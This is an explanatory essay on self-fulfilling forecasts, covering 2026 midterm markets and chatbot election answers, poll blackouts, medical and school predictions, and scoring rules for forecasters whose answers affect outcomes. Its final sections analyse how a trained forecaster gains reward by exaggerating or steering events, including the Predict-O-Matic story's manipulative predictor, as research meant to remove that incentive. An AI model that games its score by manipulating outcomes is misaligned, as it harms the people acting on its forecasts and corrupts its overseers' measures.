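Prediction markets had become far more popular by the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Two days before the vote, *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026) reported that traders on Kalshi gave the Democrats a 92% chance of winning the House and a 69% chance of winning the Senate. Prices on its rival Polymarket were similar. Several political scientists told Croucher that the markets largely reflected the polls, so a voter who checked both was seeing much the same evidence twice.

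*Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reported the next day that the Democrats had won both chambers. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final forecasts, which ranged from 84% to 98% for the House and from about 50% to 82% for the Senate. Morris's own model gave the 98% forecast. It scores best because the Democrats won, but one election can't show whether 98% was a better forecast than 92%.

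Prediction markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near the end as the polls became stale, according to a *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket each announced that their favourites had won 98% of races. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most American races are safe. Earlier in the year, election results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin had differed from what market prices suggested, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

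This result concerns the forecasts' accuracy and can't show whether they kept anyone from voting. The forecasts did reach many people. *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* (Ebanks, 2026) reports that ElectIt, a forecast whose code Claude wrote, had about 690,000 unique users.

### What chatbots told voters

Far fewer people got election information from an assistant than from the news. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026) describes a mid-October survey of 5,273 American adults, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of those, 76% asked about candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The reported purposes don't include asking who would win.

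Suppose, generously, that all 8% heard a forecast of 70% in the race above. If both sides reacted, the lead would shrink by about 54 votes. If only the leader's supporters reacted, it would shrink by about 1,400, and the leader's true chance would be 69%. That one-point difference is well within a forecast's ordinary error, so for a large, well-polled race in 2026 an assistant could simply give the baseline forecast. The answer would change if the share of voters who use chatbots grew several times over, or if those users mostly belonged to one party.

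Neither OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* nor Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) contains a rule about forecasting winners. Both focus on other dangers. OpenAI promises politically neutral answers, bans the use of its products to discourage voting, and adds live vote counts from the Associated Press after polls close. Anthropic describes training Claude to treat political viewpoints even-handedly and testing whether it searches the web when people ask about the midterms, including about polling. Two of its models searched 92% and 95% of the time.

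Other companies' policies varied more. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Google's Gemini now answered election questions, but Google Search still left out AI-written answers to them. xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot would reportedly endorse candidates. Bernard also notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic measure a model's bias, both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against it. An assistant that refused all election forecasts might therefore look more biased by its developer's own measure.

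The most direct evidence of what assistants predicted is an informal test by a blogger. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), ten chatbots read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own model, then had to name the winner of each chamber without hedging. All ten correctly chose the Democrats for both. When Wheeler took the polls away, six expected the Republicans to keep the Senate.

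Wheeler called the first result "one opinion in ten costumes", which fits the earlier evidence that assistants share sources. The ban on hedging turned chances of around 70% into flat predictions, which an assistant shouldn't do. The test recorded only one answer per question from each chatbot, so it can't show what ordinary users heard.

Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day and collected nearly 275,000 answers. It asked which candidate best matched a voter's priorities, not who would win. At least one chatbot disagreed with the others on 42% of the questions. Their choices were also more one-sided than the polls in seven of eight races. In Ohio, for example, the Democrat Sherrod Brown led by 4.6 points in the polls and by 23 points in the chatbots' choices. A reader could easily mistake the 23-point lead for a forecast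 of a landslide, but it only reflects how often the chatbots matched him to the priority in the question.

AI can also imitate a poll by generating the answers voters might give. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared these synthetic polls with averages of real ones in 14 races. The synthetic polls typically missed the margin by 8.3 points, and the averages of real polls missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys, so it has an interest in this result, but an assistant should still start from real polls when it has them.

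Errors about how to vote may have mattered more than any forecast. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic mistakes at rates of up to 48%. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes similar problems in a study of more than 150,000 answers. A forecast might make a few voters in a hundred less inclined to vote, but a wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting altogether.

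### Poll blackouts

Many countries forbid publishing polls just before an election. Italy's ban lasts 15 days, South Korea's six and Spain's five, while France's covers election day and the day before. Supporters want to give voters a quiet period and to stop misleading last-minute polls that nobody has time to rebut. Critics say that parties and wealthy investors still commission private polls, so the ban keeps only ordinary voters uninformed. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban in 1998 as an unjustified limit on free expression.

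People can also get around the bans. Spaniards can read late polls in a newspaper from neighbouring Andorra, and Italian websites have published them disguised as the results of horse races. An assistant that searches the web could find such figures and repeat them to anyone who asks. Legislators wrote these laws mostly for newspapers and broadcasters, so it may be unclear whether a private reply counts as publication. But an assistant that kept forecasting during a blackout would have an unusually large influence, because most other forecasts would have stopped. It would be safer for the assistant to stop forecasting that country's races for the whole period, whoever is ahead, and to give the law as its reason.

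The evidence for withholding information is much stronger on election day than in the weeks before, given what happened in the French territories. Britain, Germany and other countries ban publishing exit polls until voting ends, and an assistant could follow the same rule everywhere. OpenAI's live counts start only after polls close, but American polls close at different times. Californians with hours left to vote can see a count that shows one party winning the House in the eastern states. If an assistant held back projections of who will control Congress until the last polls close, users would have to wait only a short time.

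### "Who will win?"

Suppose a user asks about an imaginary Senate race a week before the vote. The polling average has Rivera at 52% and Chen at 48%, a lead of four points. If polling averages typically miss the margin by 6.4 points, as they did in 2026, and errors follow a normal distribution, Rivera has about a 73% chance. A bad answer would be:

> "Rivera is going to win. The latest forecast is 73%, so this one is pretty much decided."

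The number is right, but the user can't tell whether it is a vote share or a chance, and the rest of the answer turns a likely win into a certain one. A supporter of either candidate could conclude that there is no point in voting. A better answer would be:

> "Rivera is ahead, but Chen could still win. The latest polling average has Rivera at 52% and Chen at 48%. In the 2026 Senate races, polling averages typically missed the gap between the candidates by about six points, which is more than Rivera's four-point lead. That gives Rivera roughly a 73% chance of winning and Chen roughly 27%. Those are chances, not shares of the vote, and the polls point to a close result."

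This gives both formats and explains how they relate, which should prevent some of the confusion seen in the survey. The assistant should use the same wording when Chen is ahead, and regardless of which candidate the user seems to prefer. It doesn't need to warn that forecasts can affect turnout, because at present its effect on a race this size is probably less than a point or so. If the user asks how to vote, it should link to the election office rather than give the deadline from memory.

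When a user asks who will win a town council race with no polls, the assistant should say that nobody has published a reliable forecast and offer to explain what each candidate proposes. It would have little evidence beyond name recognition and past results, and its guess might be the only forecast voters hear.

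## Answering questions about the asker's own health, studies or work

When people ask an assistant about their own lives, its answer can change the outcome even if nobody else asks the same question. For example, whether a student passes often depends on that student's effort, which the answer can affect. Election predictions differ because a single vote almost never decides the result.

A personal forecast can affect the outcome by changing how hard the asker tries. A student who hears that she will probably fail may study harder, or may stop trying. It can also influence a gatekeeper, meaning someone who treats, teaches or hires the person it describes. A teacher who asks an assistant which pupils will fail may give those pupils easier work, and a recruiter who asks which applicants will leave within a year may reject them.

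Errors are harder to catch when the assistant gives its forecast to someone deciding about a person, such as a recruiter, instead of to the person themselves. A student who disagrees with a forecast about their exam can prove it wrong by taking the exam. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because the assistant predicted they would soon quit, the applicant may not know that anyone made a forecast, and the recruiter never finds out whether they would have stayed.

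### Teachers' expectations

The most famous evidence on gatekeepers is a school experiment in which Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that randomly chosen pupils were about to make remarkable gains. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) reported that the 65 chosen pupils gained an average of 12.2 IQ points over the year, while the other 255 gained 8.4. Most of the difference came from the first two grades, which had only 19 of the chosen pupils.

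*Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five of the chosen pupils whose scores changed implausibly, including one who went from 17 to 110 and another from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappears. Rosenthal also repeated the experiment in two Midwestern schools and found no overall advantage for the chosen pupils.

Even so, the effect seems to exist. About a third of the early attempts to find it succeeded, when chance alone would have produced about one success in twenty. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the research and concluded that the effects are real but usually small, and that teachers' expectations may predict results mainly because they are accurate. Jussim estimates that accuracy explains two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and pupils' results.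 When a teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher, the pupil's results rise by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The effects can be much larger for pupils who face stigma or have a history of low marks.

More recent data point the same way. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, followed pupils in North Carolina as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers. They measured each teacher's optimism using that teacher's classes from other years. Raising a teacher's expectation by one level on a four-level scale raised a pupil's test score by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The gain generally didn't last into later years.

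An assistant's forecast could have a smaller effect than this, because teachers see their pupils every day, and Jussim notes that researchers find it much harder to mislead teachers late in the year. But the effect could also be larger. Jussim reports that diagnostic labels often shape expectations strongly, presumably because they seem scientific, and a teacher may treat a percentage from an AI system the same way.

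A gatekeeper's expectations can also change how hard people try. Hill and Jones cite research that found minority grocery store employees put in less effort under managers who were biased against minorities. *Correlations and comparisons of teacher expectations, achievement motivation, academic achievement, and creativity* describes an experiment that gave teachers false information about junior high school students' potential. About 45% of the effect on students' achievement seemed to come through their motivation. That estimate depends on statistical assumptions because the researchers did not randomly assign motivation.

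There is less evidence on what happens when students themselves hear a forecast. The closest may be a 2015 study by Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, who compared departments at a British university that gave students feedback on past exams with departments that didn't. Feedback raised later scores by 13% of a standard deviation, and the researchers found no group of students whom it discouraged. This is a reason to doubt that honest bad news usually makes students give up, although feedback on a past exam isn't a prediction of failure.

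### Warnings that produce symptoms

A forecast about symptoms can affect them even if the asker does nothing. Doctors call it the nocebo effect when people feel worse because they expect a treatment to harm them.

In 2007 Nicola Mondaini and colleagues studied men taking finasteride for an enlarged prostate. Of those whose doctors had warned them about sexual side effects, 44% reported some, compared with 15% of those who were not warned. Part of that gap may come from men noticing or mentioning problems they would have had anyway.

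The SAMSON trial, published in 2020, avoided this difficulty by comparing people with themselves. Its 60 participants had all stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, they took a statin in some months, a dummy pill in others and nothing in the rest. Their average symptom scores, out of 100, were 16.3 on the statin, 15.4 on the dummy pill and 8.0 on nothing. About 90% of the increase in symptoms on the statin therefore also occurred on the dummy pill, though this share may be lower among patients who have not complained of side effects before. Half of the participants later went back to taking statins.

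Forecasts about a person's own body can have a similar effect. In 2019 Bradley Turnwald and colleagues gave people randomly chosen results from a genetic test. Those told they had a gene variant linked to poor endurance did worse on a treadmill than before, whichever variant they really had.

An assistant still has to warn people about side effects, because some are dangerous and patients need to recognise them, but it can choose the wording. In a 1996 trial of flu vaccination, Annette O'Connor and colleagues told some patients how many people have side effects and others how many don't. The second group reported fewer side effects. "About 95 in 100 people have no muscle pain from this drug" is as accurate as "About 5 in 100 people have muscle pain from this drug", and probably causes less pain. The assistant should also say which symptoms need a doctor's attention.

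### When a forecast of death ends treatment

Researchers have estimated how often forecasts of death in intensive care are self-fulfilling. Many patients are in a coma after their heart stops, and doctors try to predict whether they will recover. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before making this prediction, because early signs are unreliable.

In 2016, Jonathan Elmer and colleagues examined the records of more than 4,000 cardiac arrest patients in North America. For a third of those who died in hospital, doctors had withdrawn life support within 72 hours because they expected severe brain damage. Based on similar patients who stayed on life support, the researchers estimated that 26% of this group would have survived, and 16% would have recovered well. These estimates may be too high, because the doctors may have seen warning signs that weren't in the records.

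*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change what happens, from "operative" ones, which change only how it happens. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from 100 patients predicted to die. If Elmer's estimate is right, the prediction changed the outcome for 26 of them, and the other 74 would have died anyway. Because all 100 die, every prediction looks correct, and the doctors can't tell which patients they could have saved.

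The same problem can stop a hospital from noticing that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

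*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that models give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would help, but the model would then learn mainly from patients whose doctors ignored a bad forecast, and those doctors may have had good reasons to expect a recovery.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that using a model can harm patients without making it look any less accurate. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It uses a model to predict who will live another six months, and treats only the patients with the best chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst chances, so they lose the treatment, even though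 it works best on fast-growing tumours.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours but raises six-month survival for fast ones from 30% to 50%.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors with slow tumours | Survivors with fast tumours | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
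| Slow tumours only (after the model) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the AUC goes up because the patients with the worst forecasts now do even worse.

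A hypothetical hospital used to give nobody radiotherapy, but starts giving it to patients with fast tumours because the model predicts they are at high risk. Twenty more patients survive, and the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. An inspector who judged both models by AUC would withdraw this one and keep the harmful one.

Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed at the cancer centre, because the model gave patients with fast tumours a 50% chance of survival and only 30% survived. But the helpful model's forecasts would also be off by 20 points. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients. Either the doctors treat the same people as before, or the treatment doesn't affect the people whose care changed.

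The calibration error may not last, either. If the cancer centre retrains its model on the new records, the model will predict a 30% chance for patients with fast tumours. It will then be well calibrated and have an AUC of 0.70, and the lower prediction will seem to confirm that treating these patients is futile.

These proofs cover a simple case with two kinds of patient, at a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment.

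The same advice applies when a patient asks an assistant about her chances. If a woman with a fast-growing tumour hears only "50%", she might refuse radiotherapy as pointless. If she hears "50% with radiotherapy and 30% without", she can see what she would be giving up.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The cancer centre's forecasts changed too much, but it is unclear whether the forecasts used in Wisconsin's schools changed anything. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools an estimate of each grade 5 to 8 pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out low, moderate or high. Schools were supposed to help high-risk pupils first, so a successful warning would prevent the outcome it predicted.

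Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the forecasts with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Around 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, as did 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The scores ranked pupils well, but the predicted percentages were much too low. For example, about 80% of white pupils with a score of about 35% graduated.

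Any effect of the warnings was too small to explain the 45-point gap. The researchers compared otherwise similar pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for the high-risk label. Being on the high-risk side raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped a little or not at all.

A warning can't help unless somebody acts on it. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) gives tutoring and financial support as examples of actions that must follow a forecast of poor grades. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin never told schools exactly how to respond to a score, and it didn't systematically record what they did. Perdomo and colleagues also found that the state could have targeted help equally well by looking only at schools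 and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

Some students thought the label did harm. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student, told reporters that "you're not even giving them a chance", according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students call the words "high risk" unmotivating and say many students were surprised to learn that the system existed. If most students never knew their label, it can hardly have discouraged them directly, but a prediction that an assistant gives a student in answer to their own question could.

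### Questions the asker is still deciding

Some personal questions are about a choice the asker hasn't made yet, such as "Will I leave my job?" Philosophers disagree about whether people can predict their own choices while still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people can't sensibly put a probability on an option that is up to them. One reason is that probabilities are supposed to guide bets, and a person who has bet on resigning can win by resigning. Alan Hájek replied in 2016 that people make such predictions all the time. For example, someone reading a menu can think "I'll probably have the fish" while still deciding what to order.

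This argument applies only to the person deciding, so an assistant can still estimate a 70% chance that the user will resign. The estimate may be correct, but it is of little use to the user, who needs to know about the pay, the prospects and the risk of unemployment. It could also do harm if the user takes it to mean that the matter is settled.

"What happens if I do this?" is usually the better question to answer, for the same reason that conditional forecasts work for public events. A smoker might ask, "Will I manage to quit?" According to a 2023 Cochrane review of randomised trials, about 6 in 100 people quit for at least six months without medication or e-cigarettes, and about 14 in 100 do so with the drug varenicline. A smoker who hears only the first figure might decide not to bother, but hearing both gives them a reason to see a doctor.

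The assistant has to check that a statistic measures what an action causes. Suppose 90% of students who attend every tutorial pass, compared with 60% of the rest. Keen students are more likely to attend and would often have passed anyway, so a student who starts attending shouldn't expect their chance of passing to rise by 30 percentage points. Without a trial or similar evidence, the assistant can say that attending probably helps, but not by how much.

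A plain forecast of the user's behaviour is useful when a decision today depends on what the user will do later. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found in 2006 that American gym members who paid over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when passes would have cost them $10 a visit. Someone choosing a membership would benefit from hearing, "People who sign up usually go about once a week."

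### How much the asker wants to know

A patient with a serious illness may need a frank prognosis to decide about treatment, money and how to spend the time left. In 1998 Jane Weeks and colleagues found that patients with advanced cancer who overestimated their chances were more likely to prefer aggressive treatment. Patients who preferred it received more of it but didn't live longer than similar patients. False hope can therefore lead people to choose treatment that makes them less comfortable without giving them more time.

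Andrea Enzinger and colleagues reported in 2015 that 71% of 590 patients with advanced cancer wanted their doctor to tell them their life expectancy, but only 18% remembered a doctor doing so. Those who remembered were no more sad or anxious than the others. Doctors may have been more open with patients who seemed likely to cope, so this doesn't prove that being told is harmless for everyone, and 29% of the patients didn't say they wanted to be told.

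In SPIKES, a widely taught method for breaking bad news, the doctor asks how much the patient wants to know before explaining the results. An assistant can do the same when someone shares a scan report and asks what it means: "I can explain the treatment options, or I can also go through the survival statistics. Which would you prefer?" As with refusals, it should do this for every serious diagnosis, so that the question doesn't reveal a poor prognosis. If a user has already asked, "What are my chances of living five years?", asking whether they want the statistics would be evasive.

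Once the user has chosen, the assistant should give the real number, because if it softened bad news, users couldn't trust its good news. It should also give the range. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned in 1982 that he had a cancer with a median survival of eight months. He pointed out that half of patients live longer than the median, some for many years, and he himself lived for another 20 years.

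### "Will I pass?"

Suppose a student has an exam in three weeks with a pass mark of 50. Her practice scores so far are 44, 47 and 51. A flattering answer would be:

> "You've got this! You're clearly working hard, and I'm sure you'll pass."

If she believes it, she may stop revising when she most needs to continue. A bare base rate is no better:

> "About 68% of students pass this exam."

That figure includes students who scored 80 in practice, and it doesn't help her decide what to study tonight. A better answer would be:

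> "If you took the exam today, I think you'd have about an even chance of passing. Your scores have gone up each time, and you have three weeks left. You lost most of your marks on probability, which is worth 30 of the 100. With six more marks there last time, you'd have scored 57. Do you want to try a probability question now?"

The estimate is for an exam taken today, so it stays accurate whether she reacts by studying harder or by giving up. The rest of the answer covers what she can change.

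### "Will my business survive?"

The owner of a new café has $24,000 left and is losing $3,000 a month. Again, an assistant could flatter or recite a statistic:

> "With your passion, I'm sure the café will be a success."

> "Half of new businesses fail within five years."

The flattery could cost the owner the rest of her savings. The statistic is roughly right about closures in the United States, but not all closures are failures. Brian Headd found in 2003 that about a third of owners whose businesses had closed considered them successful at the time. A better answer would start with her accounts:

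> "At this rate, your money will run out in about eight months. If you earn $4 from each customer after ingredients and open every day, you need about 25 more customers a day to break even. I'd decide now how much of the $24,000 you're willing to lose, and what you'd need to see by spring to keep going. About half of new businesses close within five years, but you'll learn much more from your own sales over the next few months than from that average."

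Someone who hasn't opened a business yet has no sales to go by, so the base rate matters more. Founders tend to be too confident. When Arnold Cooper and colleagues surveyed almost 3,000 new American business owners in the 1980s, 81% put their chance of success at 7 in 10 or higher, and a third said they were certain to succeed.

If an assistant gives everyone the same base rate, it can discourage people whose chances are better than that. Suppose half the people thinking of starting a business have strong plans and a 70% chance that the business will last five years, while the other half have weak plans and a 30% chance. If the assistant tells all of them "50%", some of the people with strong plans may give up.

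| Who gives up | Businesses that open | Share that last five years | Lasting businesses lost | Closures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of strong plans, 5% of weak | 875,000 | 48% | 77,500 | 47,500 |
| 5% of strong plans, 20% of weak | 875,000 | 52% | 47,500 | 77,500 |

The 50% forecast looks accurate in both rows, so the assistant's record wouldn't show which kind of founder it had discouraged. The top row is dangerous because 50% is too low for the strong plans and too high for the weak ones. If the assistant first asked about likely customers, costs and savings, it could give the two groups different answers.

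## Training and scoring a forecaster whose answers affect its score

Developers train an AI forecaster by scoring its forecasts against what happened and adjusting the model to improve its scores. If people react to the forecasts, the model can also score better by making events easier to predict.

### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

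Suppose an event has a 70% chance whatever anyone says about it. A forecaster who reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.210. Any other report gives a worse expected score, such as 0.233 for a report of 85%. A scoring rule is *proper* if honest reporting always gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well.

Some natural-looking scoring rules aren't proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, instead of the square of that gap. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would then expect an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Developers often train language models by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), models trained this way are likely to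 be overconfident.

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring, which Boeken and colleagues quote, but most later work relied on it without stating it.

### When 85% scores better than an honest 70%

Now suppose that people react. Announcing 70% leaves the chance at 70%, so 70% is self-consistent, but each 10 points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 3 points. The response curve is f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, and the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

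expected score = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The squared term is the forecast's error. The other term measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when the true chance is 50%.

| Forecast | True chance afterwards | Error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.005 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
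| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The report with the best score is 85%, even though it is 10.5 percentage points too high. The error lowers the score by 0.011, but the event has become more predictable, which raises the score by 0.020. A report of 100% scores the same as an honest one.

A slight exaggeration scores better than an honest forecast because it adds very little error while making the outcome more predictable. Moving from 70% to 71% adds about 0.00005 in error and removes about 0.0012 in unpredictability, roughly 25 times as much. Using another proper scoring rule can reduce the exaggeration without eliminating it. Under the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models to predict text, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best report in this example is then about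 79.5%.

The example is a case of a model from Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, in which the true chance drifts part of the way from its original value q towards the forecast. If it moves a fraction α of the way, and α is less than a half, the best report under the Brier score is

q + α(2q − 1) / (2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0% or above 100%. With q = 70% and α = 0.3, the result is 85%. With q = 30%, it is 15%. The forecaster exaggerates in whichever direction makes the event more certain, and honesty is best only at 50%.

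Chan also models events that become less certain after an extreme forecast, such as an election in which overconfident supporters of the leader stay home. If the leader would have an 80% chance of winning without an extreme forecast, the self-consistent forecast is about 73%. But the forecaster scores best by reporting 68%, after which the true chance is 76%, because understating the lead keeps the result more predictable.

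The incentive is more dangerous when several forecasts are self-consistent. For the bank with accurate forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, a forecaster gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. That score is 0.054 (lower is better), compared with 0.09 for the accurate and harmless forecast of 10%.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and penalising reports that an audit finds to be far from the original chance. This might work for a human expert with a salary to lose, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. The auditor would also need a good estimate of the original chance, which is what the forecaster was supposed to provide.

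### How far the problem extends

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the 85% example is typical. They prove that if you pick a response curve at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the report that scores best under a smooth, strictly proper scoring rule is almost never self-consistent.

If there are only two possible outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, as long as the designer knows a limit on the curve's slope. But accuracy then has to matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With a slope of 0.3, the exponential rule must penalize a mistake near 67% about 150 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50% to keep the error to one point. Keeping the error to half a point raises that ratio to about 22,000. Every rule with this guarantee provably has a similar imbalance. A model trained with the exponential rule might therefore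 forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. To see how large the errors might be under the Brier score, the researchers generated 1,000 random response curves for events with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished in time. In those runs, the best-scoring report missed the true probabilities by 0.100 on average, and a quarter of the reports missed by more than 0.138. These figures are straight-line distances between the reported and true probabilities, so 0.100 is like overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The results suggest that large errors don't require an unusual curve, though random curves can't show how much influence real forecasters have.

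#### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts can stay accurate however people react, but they don't remove the forecaster's incentive to influence what people choose. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with surgery and a 25% chance with tablets, and picks whichever option the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the patient chooses surgery and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives surgery a 20% chance and tablets an accurate 25%, the patient takes the tablets, which halves their chance of recovery. The expected score improves to 0.19 because the result with tablets is easier to predict, and nobody tests the false forecast for surgery.

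These numbers come from Boeken and colleagues. They prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct conditional forecasts for every way people might respond, and they offer two remedies.

One approach is to reward the forecaster mainly for the patient's result. If it earns 1 point when the patient recovers and up to 0.2 more for accuracy, honest forecasts earn 0.65 on average, while the false forecast for surgery earns 0.41. The accuracy bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the two treatments' recovery rates, here 0.25, or the forecaster could again score higher by sending the patient to the worse treatment. This method suits cases where everyone agrees on what a good result is and the patient follows the forecasts. A developer who rewarded an election forecaster for the result would be rewarding it for steering the election.

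Their other remedy is to grade only the forecast's error and ignore the event's unpredictability. In the earlier example, the honest forecast then scores better, with an error of 0 against 0.011 for the 85% forecast. But a single outcome doesn't reveal the true chance, so the grader has to estimate the error from many similar cases. If the forecaster announces 85% on 200 similar days and the event happens on 149 of them, the estimated error is (0.745 − 0.85)², less a small correction for chance, or about 0.010. A one-time bank failure gives the grader nothing to average. The bank's three self-consistent forecasts also all have zero error, so this score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the calm one.

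Boeken and colleagues also mention Rubi Hudson's (2025) proposal to have several forecasters compete, so that one gains only what the others lose. Making an event more predictable helps all of them and so gives none an advantage.

### Would a trained model exploit its influence?

These results describe a forecaster that knows the response curve and picks the report with the best expected score. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores whether a system built only to predict accurately might come to behave this way. *Real-Life Examples* lists the story's main worries. People act on the machine's answers, so stocks rise when it predicts they will. The machine might also favour a dull or terrible world, since a boot stamping on a face forever would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The incentive is the same one that turned 70% into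 85%, but this system has far more influence.

The story also describes the reverse danger, in which a trader bets on an unlikely event and then makes it happen. By the end, the machine plans strategically, and it survives training because its useful predictions outweigh the inaccuracies its manipulation causes.

People sometimes exploit scores they can influence. ReplicationMarkets, a contest to predict which scientific studies would replicate, paid some prizes by comparing participants' answers with one another, long before the replications were done. In one round, the organisers found that about a third of the surveys came from a coordinated "attack".

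Whether AI models would do the same depends on their training. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) argues that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, is unlikely to produce a model that schemes to affect the world, even though such a model could do well on its training objective. That is plausible for a model trained only on old data, because influencing the world would never have improved its score. But a model can learn to influence the world without scheming. If its exaggerated forecasts get better grades because people react to them, training will reinforce exaggeration, even if nothing in the model represents why it works.

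### Three ways to remove the incentive

#### Hold the outcome fixed

The forecast p affects the expected score both directly and by changing the event's chance. A developer can remove the model's incentive to influence events by adjusting p while treating the chance as fixed. In the example, the model announces 85% and the event happens 74.5% of the time. The best forecast for those recorded outcomes is 74.5%, so the model announces that next. The chance falls to 71.4%, then to 70.4%, and the forecast settles at 70%.

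This training method applies the repeated correction used earlier for the ring road. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to match recorded answers, does this automatically. Reinforcement learning may not, because it tries different answers and reinforces those that earned the most reward, including reward that came from influencing the event. Holding the outcome fixed removes the incentive to choose one self-consistent forecast over another, but training that starts near a harmful self-consistent forecast can still end there.

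#### Score only forecasts that nobody saw

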